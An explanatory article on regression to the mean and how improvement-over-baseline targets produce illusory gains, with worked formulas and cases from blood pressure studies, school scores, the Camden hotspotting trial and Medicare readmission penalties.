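# Regression to the mean and illusory improvement over a baseline

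## Regression to the mean and targets for improvement

Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases with extreme scores to score closer to the average when measured again, even if nothing about them has changed. Anyone who selects cases because they scored badly, or who pays for a rise in a score, will therefore see some improvement that nobody caused.

In *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, the statistician Stephen Senn (2011) simulated the diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two numbers in a reading) of 1,000 people on two occasions, with no treatment in between. The average was close to 90 mmHg both times, with much the same spread. On the first occasion, 285 people had readings above 95, a common cut-off for high blood pressure. On the second, those same people averaged more than 2 mmHg lower. A clinic that called back only the 285 would see its patients improve, some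 of them enough to leave the high group. It would miss the people who had moved from normal to high, and the improvement disappears when they are included.

A person's true level is the average score they would get over many repeated measurements under unchanged conditions. Any one reading differs from the true level by some noise, the part of the score that varies by chance from one measurement to the next, for example because of a bad night's sleep or a hurried climb up the clinic stairs. The baseline is the first measurement, and the follow-up is the later one that people compare with it to measure change.

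Some people with the highest baselines have a high true level, while others have a fairly ordinary one but were measured on an unlucky day. The unlucky outnumber the lucky in this group, because bad luck helped push people over the line and good luck kept others under it. At follow-up everyone's measurement has new noise, good and bad luck balance out, and the group's average moves back towards that of the population. It moves only part of the way because true levels differ. If a whole class guessed every answer on a true/false test, the top tenth would fall all the way back to the class average on a second test, but if luck played no part, they would not fall at all. This applies to averages, and any one patient may well get worse.

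The 2 mmHg in Senn's simulation is an illusory gain: measured improvement that would have appeared with no change in true level.

### Galton's heights and Kahneman's flight instructors

The scientist Francis Galton first noticed the effect in the sizes of seeds in the 1870s, then looked for it in people. *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. Galton multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to put them on the male scale, then averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parent" height. The children tended to differ from the population average in the same direction as their parents, but by only about two-thirds as much. A couple three inches above average would have children about two inches above it.

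Regression to the mean is, as Senn puts it, "not about genetics but about statistics". Galton took it for a law of heredity. He reasoned that a child inherits partly from its parents and partly from more remote ancestors, who are average as a group and so dilute the parents' peculiarity. But his own table also showed regression from children to parents, with the mid-parent of an exceptional man deviating from the average only one-third as much as the man does. Children do not pass their height to their parents, so dilution by ancestry cannot explain regression in both directions.

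Galton also devised a mechanical model, the quincunx, which Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, use to explain the backward reading. Small balls drop through rows of pins and pile up in a bell shape. If the balls are stopped in compartments halfway down and then released, those from a given compartment land, on average, about straight below it. But most of the balls that end up in a compartment far out at the bottom came from nearer the middle, because the middle held many more balls that could stray outwards than the extreme held balls that could stray inwards. Bad scores arise in the same way, because there are many more middling patients who can have a bad day than very ill ones who can have a good day.

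Regression to the mean requires only an imperfect correlation between two measurements. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) point out that when two measures have equal spread, saying that one regresses towards the mean given the other is logically the same as saying that their correlation is below one. Looking for a special cause of the regression therefore means looking for a special cause of the imperfect correlation.

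People look for other causes of changes that regression to the mean can explain. Daniel Kahneman encountered an example at a flight school where instructors had followed psychologists' advice to praise every well-flown manoeuvre. The instructors objected that pilots praised for a difficult manoeuvre usually did worse on the next try, while those reprimanded for a bad one usually did better. Their observations were correct, but a pilot's skill changes slowly between attempts while luck changes at once, so a worse try tends to follow an exceptionally good one whatever the instructor says. To demonstrate this, Kahneman had each instructor in a group toss two coins at a target behind his back, without feedback. Those who did best on the first toss mostly did worse on the second, and those who did worst mostly improved.

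People trained in statistics make this error too. When Kahneman and Tversky put the flight-school problem to graduate students in psychology, who had surely studied regression, none of them named it as a possible cause. The students suggested instead that praise might not work, or that it made pilots overconfident. Kahneman and Tversky also asked a plainer question. They told the students that someone had scored 140 on an IQ test and that a test score is the sum of a "true" score and a random error, then asked for a range for the true score. Of 108 students, 73 gave a range centred on 140. Only 24 correctly shifted it down towards the average, because a score that high probably includes some luck. The other 11 shifted it up. Most of the students treated a noisy baseline as the true level, and anyone who does that will mistake later regression for change.

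### What an improvement target is, and why people use one

The instructors' mistake is more serious when money or a formal reward, rather than just an opinion, depends on the change. An improvement-over-baseline target is a goal, payment or reward that depends on follow-up minus baseline, not on the level reached.

Several health care programmes set improvement targets. CMS, the agency that runs the American public insurance programme Medicare, scheduled a ten-year trial called ACCESS to begin in July 2026. Organisations that treat chronic illness will earn full payment only if enough of their patients reach set outcomes. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* counts a blood pressure patient as a success if their systolic pressure (the upper number) finishes below 130 mmHg or at least 15 mmHg below baseline. The second option is an improvement target, which someone who starts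 at 160 would meet by reaching 145. Medicare's hospital payment rules apply the idea to whole institutions. The text on FindLaw defines a hospital's "improvement threshold" as its own performance during the baseline period.

Massachusetts set improvement goals for its schools in 1999, and its education department compared each school's average score in 2000 with its average the year before. Most of the worst-performing schools met their goals, while many schools with excellent reputations missed theirs. Regression to the mean alone would produce this pattern, but so would a real effort concentrated on weak schools, and the two years' averages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

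AI training can also reward improvement over a baseline. Suppose a developer trains a language model by reinforcement learning, which shifts the model's behaviour towards whatever earns a numerical reward. The model answers a problem, then revises its answer, and the reward is the revised answer's score minus the first answer's score. The developer uses the difference because they want the model to get better at correcting itself, and a reward based only on the final score would be just as high for a good first answer left unchanged as for an equally good revision.

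A target for the level reached rewards people for where they started. If ACCESS paid only for readings under 130, a clinic would benefit from enrolling the patient at 134 and turning away the patient at 170, who might come down by thirty points and still earn it nothing. CMS says it sets the required result relative to each patient's starting point to weaken the incentive to avoid people who start far from control. It also describes the 15 points as the smallest change that matters clinically, with 130 remaining the real aim. Schools whose pupils start with low attainment have the same complaint about league tables of raw scores, which largely reflect who enrolled. Subtracting the baseline removes the advantage of a good start and lets a payer credit real progress in a patient or pupil who is still doing badly. These are good reasons to use improvement targets, and anyone who argues against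 such targets without considering them will end up recommending something worse.

### Two ways for chance to get in

Chance can affect results from the start, through the choice of cases. Many programmes aim to help people in a bad state, so they enrol people who have done badly on some measure. J-PAL's *Regression to the mean*, an explainer from a research centre that promotes randomised trials of social programmes, gives as examples a food programme for patients with uncontrolled diabetes, a care programme for people with two or more hospital stays in six months, and tutoring for children who have fallen behind their grade. Bad luck outweighs good in such a group's baselines but not in its follow-ups, so the group's average improves whether or not any money depends on it.

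Choosing which results to credit at follow-up can also reward chance. If a clinic enrolled all of Senn's 1,000 people, healthy and ill alike, their average would not change. But because the correlation between the two readings is just under 0.8, many people's readings would rise and many would fall. An insurer that paid for every fall and charged nothing for every rise would pay out a large sum even though the population as a whole had not improved. Some of that money would be for people whose baseline was high by chance, and some for people whose follow-up was low by chance.

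Selecting patients for a bad baseline and crediting only their improvements require different checks. The first makes the group's average change misleading, while the second can make the total of credited gains wrong even when the group average is accurate. ACCESS is open to both problems. It makes its higher first-period payment only for patients with at least one measure off target at baseline. A clinic then gets credit for patients who improve enough, and full payment once half of its patients meet all their targets. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* says that a small share of applicants may be randomly assigned to a control group, which should reveal any regression in the trial as a whole, but a clinic's payment still depends on each patient's baseline. How often noise alone would change a patient's reading by 15 points can be calculated from how much that patient's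 readings vary.

### Regressional Goodhart

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Economists, AI researchers and others now use "Goodhart's law" for almost any case in which pursuing a proxy (the thing measured) fails to achieve the goal (the thing wanted). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that Scott Garrabrant had proposed earlier.

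Regression to the mean under an improvement target is an example of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error. In extremal Goodhart, pressure on the proxy moves things into a region where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher raises the marks of pupils who have learned nothing more. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. The stock example, possibly a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

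Garrabrant models regression to the mean as proxy = goal + noise. If someone chooses the cases with the highest proxy values, some will be there because the goal value is high, some because the noise is high, and most because of a bit of both. On average, then, their goal values will be lower than their proxy values. Even if the noise averages zero over all cases, it averages above zero among the chosen ones, because they were chosen for their high proxy values. The winner's curse, the overestimate that results from taking the best of several noisy scores at face value, is the same effect. A more accurate measure narrows the gap, but any inexact measure leaves one, and Manheim and Garrabrant write that the effect "cannot be avoided".

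For an improvement target the goal is a change in true level and the proxy is follow-up minus baseline. Write each measurement as true level plus noise, subtract, and the result is:

measured change = change in true level + (noise at follow-up − noise at baseline)

Subtracting the baseline score from the follow-up score leaves a difference that contains the noise of both measurements. The two errors are independent, so they do not cancel, and bad luck at baseline adds to the measured gain just as good luck at follow-up does. The subtraction removes the stable part of each case's score, its starting position, as the designer of the target intended, but that part also provided most of the information in the original scores. A test that ranks pupils well can therefore be a poor guide to which of them progressed most.

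Garrabrant considers regressional Goodhart by far the mildest of the four types and also the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same. It is mild because, if noise is the only problem, the option with the highest score still has the highest expected value, even though its score overestimates that value. The overestimate therefore doesn't change which option to choose, but anyone who pays according to the size of the measured gain will tend to pay too much.

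When improvement is measured as a difference, even the ranking of cases can be wrong. Of two patients with the same measured fall in blood pressure, the one with the more extreme first reading has probably improved less, other things being equal, because regression to the mean accounts for more of the fall. In the one-line model, nobody can tell beforehand which cases have favourable noise, but a clinic with an improvement target can make a decent guess by looking at the baselines. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that an agent with other aims can cause harm by aggravating the regressional effect that is always present. A clinic would do this if it deliberately enrolled patients on their worst days.

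## How large the illusory gain is

Regression to the mean can account for anywhere from a trivial part of a measured improvement to all of it. Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005) point out in *Regression to the mean: what it is and how to deal with it* that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when analysts look at follow-up scores only for cases selected by their baseline scores. A simple model of scores gives a formula for how both factors influence the effect.

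In an imaginary example, 1,000 schools give their pupils a similar test two years running. The schools' true levels average 60 points, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 8. Noise, such as the luck of which children are in the year group, has a standard deviation of 6. No school's true level changes between the two tests.

### The gain of a single school

As before, each score is a true level plus noise, and here only the noise changes between the two years. Assume that the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the true level or with the other year's noise. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) then add up. True levels contribute 64 and noise 36, so measured scores have a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Reliability, or ρ, is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from differences in true level:

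ρ = 64 / (64 + 36) = 0.64

This is also the correlation between the two years' scores if nothing real has changed, because the true level is all the two scores share.

A school that scored 50 is ten points below average. A mixture of real shortfall and bad luck is a more likely explanation than either alone, because small deviations are more common than large ones. If true levels and noise both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the most likely mixture is 6.4 points of real shortfall and 3.6 points of bad luck, in proportion to the variances of 64 and 36. That is about 1.3 times as likely as a true level of 50 with no luck involved, and 2.4 times as likely as an average school having ten points of bad luck. It is also the average mixture, so schools that score 50 have an average true level of 53.6. Their noise averages zero in the second year, so their average score that year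 is 53.6.

In general, cases that score d points below the average have true levels only ρd below it, on average. Their follow-up scores will also be ρd below, which gives:

average gain with no real change = d − ρd = (1 − ρ)d

A school at 50 gains 3.6 points on average and a school at 40 gains 7.2. A school at 70 loses 3.6.

Regression to the mean also occurs when the population average changes. William Trochim, in the online *Research Methods Knowledge Base*, gives the example of a group that starts at 30 when the population average is 50, on a test with a correlation of 0.5 between the two occasions. If everyone's true level rises by 15 points, the group's average will rise by 25, of which 10 points are regression.

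The rule also works on real data. Bland (2004), in *Regression towards the mean*, used the pulse rates of 185 students, each measured by two observers. The first readings averaged 72.6 beats a minute, and the correlation between observers was 0.675. Students whose first reading was above 90 averaged 100.2, or 27.6 above the mean. The rule predicts that their second readings would average 72.6 + 0.675 × 27.6, or 91.2. The actual average was 90.4.

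### Choosing the worst tenth

A programme usually takes everyone below some cut-off, so its illusory gain depends on how far below average those cases are as a group. For a normal distribution there is a standard expression for this distance, and multiplying it by 1 − ρ gives the formula in Linden (2026), in *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination*:

illusory gain = σ(1 − ρ) × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

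Here σ is the standard deviation of measured scores and z is the number of standard deviations from the average to the cut-off. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of cases beyond it.

For the worst tenth of the schools, z is 1.28, which puts the cut-off at about 47.2 points. The curve's height there is 0.1755. Dividing that by 0.1 shows that these 100 schools average 1.755 standard deviations, or 17.55 points, below the mean, which is a score of 42.45. At follow-up they are 0.64 × 17.55 points below the mean and average 48.77, so they have gained about 6.3 points without any intervention.

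The best tenth fall by the same amount, from 77.55 to 71.23, while the 800 schools in between average 60 both times, so the overall average does not change. The schools do not become more alike either, because the second year has its own worst tenth, which again averages 42.45. It contains about 42 of the original hundred schools and 58 others. This new worst tenth averaged 48.77 the year before, so anyone who selected it and looked back would see a 6.3-point decline and might look for a cause.

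*Effect of regression to the mean on decision making in health care* (Morton and Torgerson, 2003) describes the same movement in hospital league tables. Most of the worst hospitals will climb after a government gives them extra resources, and the best will fall after it rewards them. Morton and Torgerson point out that a government can therefore make an initiative look justified by aiming it at the bottom of the table.

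Individual schools vary around the average gain of 6.3 points. About 79 of the worst hundred score higher in the second year and 21 score lower still. But the average over a hundred schools has a standard error of only about 0.8 points, so the gain is about eight standard errors from zero. An ordinary significance test would appear to give overwhelming evidence of improvement, and with more schools the evidence would look stronger still. But average scores would rise even if the programme were ineffective, because of regression to the mean. Linden's method for planning studies therefore tests the measured change against the regression that the formula predicts.

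The size of the effect varies widely with the reliability of the measure and the severity of the selection. This table gives the illusory gain in points when measured scores have a standard deviation of 10:

| Reliability | Worst half | Worst tenth | Worst hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.64 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 13.3 |

Even with a reliability of 0.8, which many researchers would call good, the worst-scoring tenth will improve by an average of about a third of a standard deviation on retest without any treatment. Many real programmes have effects no larger than that.

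### Why those who started worst seem to gain most

Noise alone makes the cases that started worst appear to gain most, because bad luck in the first year both lowers a school's baseline and raises its measured gain. Evaluators often report this pattern and take it as a sign that a programme helped the people who needed it.

For the 1,000 schools, the covariance of baseline and change is −36, the negative of the baseline noise variance. The change contains two years' noise, so its standard deviation is √72, or about 8.5. Dividing −36 by the product of the baseline and change standard deviations, 10 × 8.5, gives a correlation of −0.42. In general, when nothing real changes and the spread stays the same, the correlation is −√((1 − ρ)/2), which would be −0.71 if the scores were pure noise. Fontanari and Santos (2025) derive the corresponding slope, −(1 − ρ), in *When correcting for regression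 to the mean is worse than no correction at all*. For these schools, each extra point at baseline goes with 0.36 points less gain on average.

Bland cites an Australian trial of treatment for mildly raised blood pressure. Among patients given only a placebo, average diastolic pressure fell by 5.0 mmHg in those who measured 95 to 99 at screening, 7.4 in those at 100 to 104, and 9.2 in those at 105 to 109. A placebo is unlikely to work best on the most severe cases, so regression probably explains at least part of this pattern. Morton and Torgerson similarly think that much of the apparent placebo effect on menopausal symptoms is regression.

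Stroke researchers have argued over a correlation of this kind for years. According to the "proportional recovery rule", most patients regain about 70% of the function they have lost, and some studies reported that baseline scores explained over 90% of the variation in recovery. *Recovery after stroke* (Hope, Friston and colleagues, 2018) showed that such figures can arise whether or not the rule is true. If baseline and later scores were unrelated but equally spread out, the correlation between baseline and recovery would be −0.71, even though the baseline would not help predict a patient's later score. A strong correlation can also arise without noise. In one simulation, every patient regained the same 33 points on a scale that stopped at 66, but patients who started high had no room to show their full recovery, so the correlation was −0.90.

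Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) defended the rule in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*. They agreed that a correlation between baseline and change should not be tested against zero, and preferred to ask whether the spread of scores had changed. Regression alone does not change the spread, so a narrower spread at follow-up suggests that something real happened, though patients may only have reached the top of the scale. They found a link between baseline and recovery that was not an artefact in several sets of stroke data, and the rule did well against rival models. The pattern can therefore be real, but the correlation alone is not good evidence for it.

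An unchanged spread is harder to interpret. Suppose all 1,000 schools join a programme that raises true levels by 5 points on average. A school gains 0.2 points more than this for every point its true level was below average, and 0.2 points less for every point above. Gains also vary between schools for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The weaker schools really have gained more, yet measured scores still have a standard deviation of 10 at follow-up, because the other variation in gains widens the spread by as much as the catching-up narrows it. The correlation between the two years' scores is 0.51.

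Suppose instead that the programme raised every school by exactly 5 points, but the test was noisier, with a reliability of 0.51. The averages, spreads and correlation would be the same as before. Fontanari and Santos show that this ambiguity is general. Two rounds of scores are not enough to determine how much of the variance is noise, and without that figure nobody can tell whether the weaker schools caught up. Repeated baseline tests can provide it.

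Yearly changes regress to the mean, as levels do. A lucky year raises the gain from the year before and lowers the gain to the year after. If yearly changes were only noise, the correlation between one change and the next would be −0.5. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, found a correlation of −0.37 for fourth-grade maths scores in North Carolina's elementary schools, and estimated that 74% of the variance in yearly changes was temporary. Morton and Torgerson cite a similar pattern in women taking drugs for osteoporosis. More than 80% of those who lost bone in the first year gained it in the second, on the same treatment. A doctor who had switched these women to another drug after the first year would probably have credited the new drug with the gain.

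### Measurement error and passing illness

The model's single noise term combines different sources of chance variation between measurements. Chiolero and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, divide this variation into error from the measurement method and short-term biological variation. A badly fitted cuff can give a high reading to someone whose blood pressure is normal, while someone in acute pain may really have high blood pressure that day. If a clinic enrols both, both will probably have lower readings next time. Only the second person's blood pressure will have fallen, and the clinic won't have caused either lower reading.

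A school can have a bad year because its test scores understate what pupils learned or because pupils really did learn less. Kane and Staiger mention a dog barking in the car park on the day of the test, which lowers scores without affecting what pupils have learned, and a disruptive pupil, who may hold back a whole class. Both effects are temporary, so both produce regression to the mean.

The two kinds of noise fade at different speeds. Each measurement has its own error, so that part of the regression is complete at the next measurement, even an hour later, while an illness or a bad month takes time to pass. Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026) used this difference in *Not just spontaneous remission*, a study of 8,744 patients at a Swedish clinic that treats psychiatric conditions over the internet. The patients filled in a symptom questionnaire when they applied and another when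 they started treatment. On average they had improved before treatment began, though the amount varied with the diagnosis and the questionnaire.

If people apply when slowly fluctuating symptoms are at their worst, those who wait longer should improve more. Huhn and colleagues simulated symptoms whose distance from a patient's usual level shrank by 2% a day, leaving a little over half of it after four weeks. In the real data, waiting time only weakly predicted improvement in depressive symptoms. Much of the drop seems to have come quickly. Measurement error would produce a quick drop, but so could patients overstating their symptoms to get help or feeling better after talking to a clinician.

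Patients with some conditions improve substantially without treatment. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) combined 37 trials in which some patients received no treatment, some a placebo and some an active treatment. The untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations and the actively treated by 1.01, so about a quarter of the improvement under treatment would have happened anyway. Untreated nausea improved by 0.63 standard deviations, while untreated insomnia did not improve. The improvement without treatment combines regression to the mean with natural recovery. Comparison with an untreated group doesn't separate the two, but judging the treatment doesn't require separating them.

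True levels also drift over time, which complicates the choice of ρ. In North Carolina, the correlation between schools' fourth-grade maths scores was 0.77 for tests one year apart, and it fell by about 10% with each further year. Kane and Staiger attribute the slow decline to lasting changes, such as teachers leaving and new curricula. From this they estimate that only about 13% of the variance in scores was temporary. Putting 0.77 into the formula predicts that low-scoring schools will move 23% of the way back to the average. That may be a good forecast, but some of the movement would be real change in the schools. The correlation also needs to come from measurements about as far apart as the programme's own, since a correlation from tests a week apart would make the predicted regression too small.

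### Skewed scores, ceilings and mixed groups

The cut-off formula assumes that scores have the same standard deviation at baseline and follow-up. Linden also gives a general version that replaces σ(1 − ρ) with σ₁ − ρσ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations at baseline and follow-up and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the schools' follow-up scores had a standard deviation above 15.6 and the correlation stayed at 0.64, the worst tenth would fall further behind the average in points but still be closer to it in standard deviations. Bland and Altman (1994) state in *Regression towards the mean* that a case one standard deviation from the mean on one measure is, on average, only r standard deviations from the mean on the other, where r is the correlation.

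When scores are skewed, some cases may move away from the mean at follow-up. Kellen and Spektor (2026), in *Scientific Misunderstanding*, criticise Shiffrin and colleagues for calling regression to the mean universal, and point out that some distributions show regression away from the mean, including one that psychologists use for response times. With bell-shaped noise, a case tends to move towards the most common scores. In a normal distribution these are at the average, but if a few very high scores pull the average up, the most common scores lie below it. A case slightly below the average may then tend to fall further below it. Cases far out in the tail still tend to move inwards, but if the tail is long they may move less than the normal formula predicts, because a very high score is then more likely to reflect a very high true level.

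Kellen and Spektor also object that regression to the mean does not itself explain why anything changed. The objection is fair, because bad luck in the selected schools' first scores explains the change, and the formula only gives the size of the effect of that luck.

The formula also fails when scores have a floor or a ceiling, because a school that scores zero can only stay there or go up. On a single pass/fail test item, the floor and the ceiling are the only possible scores.

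Cases regress towards the average of the group they belong to, which may not be the average of everyone measured. Kellen and Spektor mention a male student whose weight we would expect to rise or fall depending on whether we compare him with all students or only with men. Suppose that half of the 1,000 schools are in poor districts and average 54, and the other half are in rich districts and average 66. Within each half, true levels have a standard deviation of about 5.3, which keeps the overall reliability at 0.64. A poor-district school that scores 54 is at its group's average, so its expected gain is zero. A rich-district school with the same score is 12 points below its group's average and will gain nearly 7 points on average. An evaluator who used only the overall average of 60 would predict a gain of 2.2 points for both.

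## Programmes that treat the worst cases and measure them again

Public programmes usually have good reasons to begin with the worst cases. In the United States, 5% of the population accounts for half of annual health spending and 1% for almost a quarter, as Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note in *Health Care Hotspotting*. If a city can afford only one team of visiting nurses, sending them to residents picked at random would waste most of their time, because few of those residents will need a hospital that year. Governments give extra money to the schools with the lowest results for similar reasons, and insurers fine the hospitals with the poorest records.

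When the record that gets a case into the programme also serves as its baseline, any regression to the mean looks like an effect of the programme in a before-and-after comparison. Narrow targeting makes this worse. Finkelstein and colleagues point out that many patients with high medical costs today will have lower costs in future, and that this pattern is stronger among patients with the highest costs. The patients on whom a programme seems likely to save the most money are therefore often the ones whose costs would have fallen the most without it.

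### Frequent hospital patients in Camden

The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers, in New Jersey, ran the best-known American programme for people who are repeatedly admitted to hospital. It used daily hospital data to find them, an approach called "hotspotting". Nurses, social workers and community health workers then visited them at home after discharge, went with them to doctors' appointments, sorted out their medicines and helped them apply for benefits. The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande made the programme famous in a *New Yorker* article, and versions of it were set up in other cities with federal money. The evidence at that stage was thin: one analysis had compared the health spending of 36 patients before and after they took part, and another had matched 149 patients at four newer sites with similar people outside the programme.

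To its credit, the Coalition then agreed to a randomised trial. Between June 2014 and September 2017, its recruiters enrolled 800 hospitalised patients. To qualify, a patient needed at least two chronic conditions, at least one other admission in the previous six months, and at least two further difficulties from a list that included homelessness, drug use and lack of social support. The trial randomly assigned half of the patients to the programme and half to usual care. Finkelstein and colleagues could match 782 of them to hospital discharge records.

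Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of the programme group had been readmitted, compared with 61.7% of the control group. After adjustment for age, earlier admissions and a few other characteristics, the programme group's rate was 0.82 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.97 points lower to 7.61 points higher. The number of readmissions, days spent in hospital and hospital charges were also similar in the two groups.

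The share of programme patients with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. This fall followed almost automatically from the entry rule. Patients could join only if they had been admitted in the earlier six months, so the "before" share was 100%, and 62% were admitted again in the later six months. The share also fell by 38 points in the control group, which no Coalition nurse visited. Without that comparison, the programme would have appeared very successful.

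The fall is much smaller if we count admissions rather than people with at least one. The programme group averaged 1.72 admissions in the six months before enrolment and 1.52 in the 180 days after discharge, while the control group went from 1.78 to 1.54. Many patients stayed very ill, and those who were readmitted were often readmitted more than once. A yes-or-no measure exaggerates the improvement when everyone must fail it at baseline, because nobody's result can get worse.

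The choice of baseline months could also make the same follow-up results look like a large success or a large failure. Finkelstein and colleagues compared the six months after enrolment with a period 12 to 18 months before it, and found that the share of patients with an admission had risen by 29 percentage points. Admissions averaged 0.74 per patient between 12 and 6 months before enrolment, rose to 1.75 in the six months before it, and then fell in both groups. Hospital records count admissions accurately, so measurement error can explain very little of this rise and fall. The programme had recruited patients during a real crisis, which later eased for many of them.

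The trial does not prove that the programme had no effect. Its results exclude the reductions of 15% to 45% that earlier trials of similar programmes had found in Medicare patients, but they are compatible with a fall of nearly six percentage points, or about one readmitted patient in ten. Finkelstein and colleagues had planned for enough patients to detect a fall of nine points, and they say that smaller reductions could matter clinically. The trial also measured only what the programme added to the care that control patients received. Other care programmes were starting in Camden at the time, and the Coalition itself was campaigning across the city to get discharged patients to a doctor within seven days.

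In its response, the Camden Coalition stressed that its patients were younger than those in other trials, had more complicated lives and went into hospital nearly twice as often. It added that the sample was too small to show whether particular groups had benefited. Both points are fair, and Finkelstein and colleagues also made them. They are reasons to think the programme may have helped some patients, but they are not evidence that it caused the 38-point fall.

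Researchers from the Coalition and the health care company Kaiser Permanente later looked for patients who had benefited. In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) found that greater participation was associated with lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days and fewer readmissions per patient at 30 and 180 days. They argue that an analysis of everyone assigned to the programme can miss such effects. They may be right, but the trial randomised who was offered help, not who accepted it, and people who keep appointments with a nurse may be people who were going to recover anyway. The study also did not report a significant difference in the original trial's main outcome, the share of patients readmitted within 180 days.

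Another possible explanation for the result was that staff had not delivered the programme as planned. Only 28% of the patients got both a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven, partly because some had no telephone or stable housing. A follow-up paper by Finkelstein, Cantor, Gubb and colleagues, listed in J-PAL's *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States*, found that the programme did improve care coordination. Better coordination was supposed to reduce readmissions, so this finding makes poor delivery a less likely explanation. According to AJMC's *Study Dissects Camden Coalition Results to Pinpoint Disconnect Between Care Coordination*, the researchers concluded that such programmes should offer more help with problems such as housing and legal issues.

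If the Coalition had relied on its before-and-after figures, there would have been no disappointing result to explain, and so no reason to investigate any of this.

### Food for patients with high blood sugar

Joseph Doyle, one of the Camden researchers, and his colleagues found a similar pattern in a "food as medicine" trial published in 2024. The patients had type 2 diabetes and did not always have enough to eat. To enter, they needed an HbA1c of at least 8%. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, and doctors commonly aim for about 7%. The programme gave one group advice from dietitians and nurses, and enough healthy groceries for ten meals a week for the whole household. The control group went on a waiting list.

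After six months, HbA1c had fallen by about 1.5 percentage points in the programme group, a drop that many doctors would regard as a great success for a new drug, but it had also fallen by about 1.3 points in the control group. The adjusted difference was 0.10 points in the programme's favour, with a confidence interval from 0.46 points in its favour to 0.25 points against it.

Regression to the mean may not account for all of the control group's 1.3-point improvement. People who volunteer for a diabetes trial may have just decided to take the illness seriously, and their own doctors may have changed their medicines after seeing the same bad result. But these causes applied to both groups, and without the waiting-list group for comparison, their effects would have been credited to the programme.

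A waiting period can also show how much patients improve before treatment. The *Hotspotters Project*, a Dutch trial for patients with problems in several areas of life, includes a control period of two to eight months before the intervention begins. The researchers expect care use and costs to regress toward the mean during that time, and a longer wait should make the fall easier to see.

### Medicare's penalties for readmission

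A government that applies a new rule to the whole country at once leaves no control group. The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which Congress created in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, cuts Medicare's payments to hospitals whose patients too often return within 30 days of discharge. For each condition it covers, Medicare calculates an excess readmission ratio over three years. This is the hospital's readmissions divided by the number that would be expected at an average hospital with similar patients. A ratio above 1 for any one of the conditions brings a penalty on all of the hospital's Medicare payments, at first up to 1% and later up to 3%. The first conditions were heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. In the first round, 2,241 of 3,128 hospitals incurred a penalty, according to Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*

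Even with three years of data, luck can affect a hospital's penalty. *Luck of the draw* describes simulations of the 2015 penalties in 1,000 hypothetical years, with random changes in which patients each hospital admitted and which were readmitted. Both the size of a hospital's penalty and its chance of getting one varied significantly across those years. Nearly all of this variation came from events after discharge, and it mattered less for hospitals with more beds.

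The penalties at first seemed to work. Readmission rates for the three conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, with the largest falls at the penalised hospitals. Ody and Cutler (2019), in *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, compare this with a driver who slows down after a speeding ticket. The ticket may have worked, but the police may also have caught the driver on an unusually fast day.

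The USC Schaeffer Center's *Do Lower Readmissions at Penalized Hospitals Signify an Effective Policy* summarises an analysis by Sushant Joshi, Neeraj Sood and colleagues of how much of the improvement came from such unusual days. They used Medicare records from 2006 to 2014 for more than 3,000 hospitals. For heart failure, hospitals with a readmission ratio above 1 in the penalty window averaged 1.086, which fell to 1.038 over the next three years. The average for the other hospitals rose from 0.917 to 0.957.

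Regression to the mean tends to make bad hospitals look better and good ones look worse, so the team counted the decline of the good hospitals as evidence for it. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the ratio compares each hospital with the average one. If the penalties had really improved the bad hospitals, the average would have improved too, and a good hospital that had not changed would have had a higher ratio than before. Two further tests better separate regression from an effect of the policy.

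In one check, Joshi and colleagues sorted the hospitals by their ratios in a measurement window about three years before the real one, then followed them as if penalties had begun. Among hospitals with heart failure ratios above 1, the average fell from 1.089 to 1.044, a drop of 0.045, compared with 0.048 under the real policy. Among the better hospitals, it rose from 0.915 to 0.948. Medicare was not penalising any hospital for readmissions during those years, so the penalties themselves cannot explain the fall. Some hospitals may have started preparing after Congress passed the law in 2010, but that would have affected only the end of the pretend follow-up.

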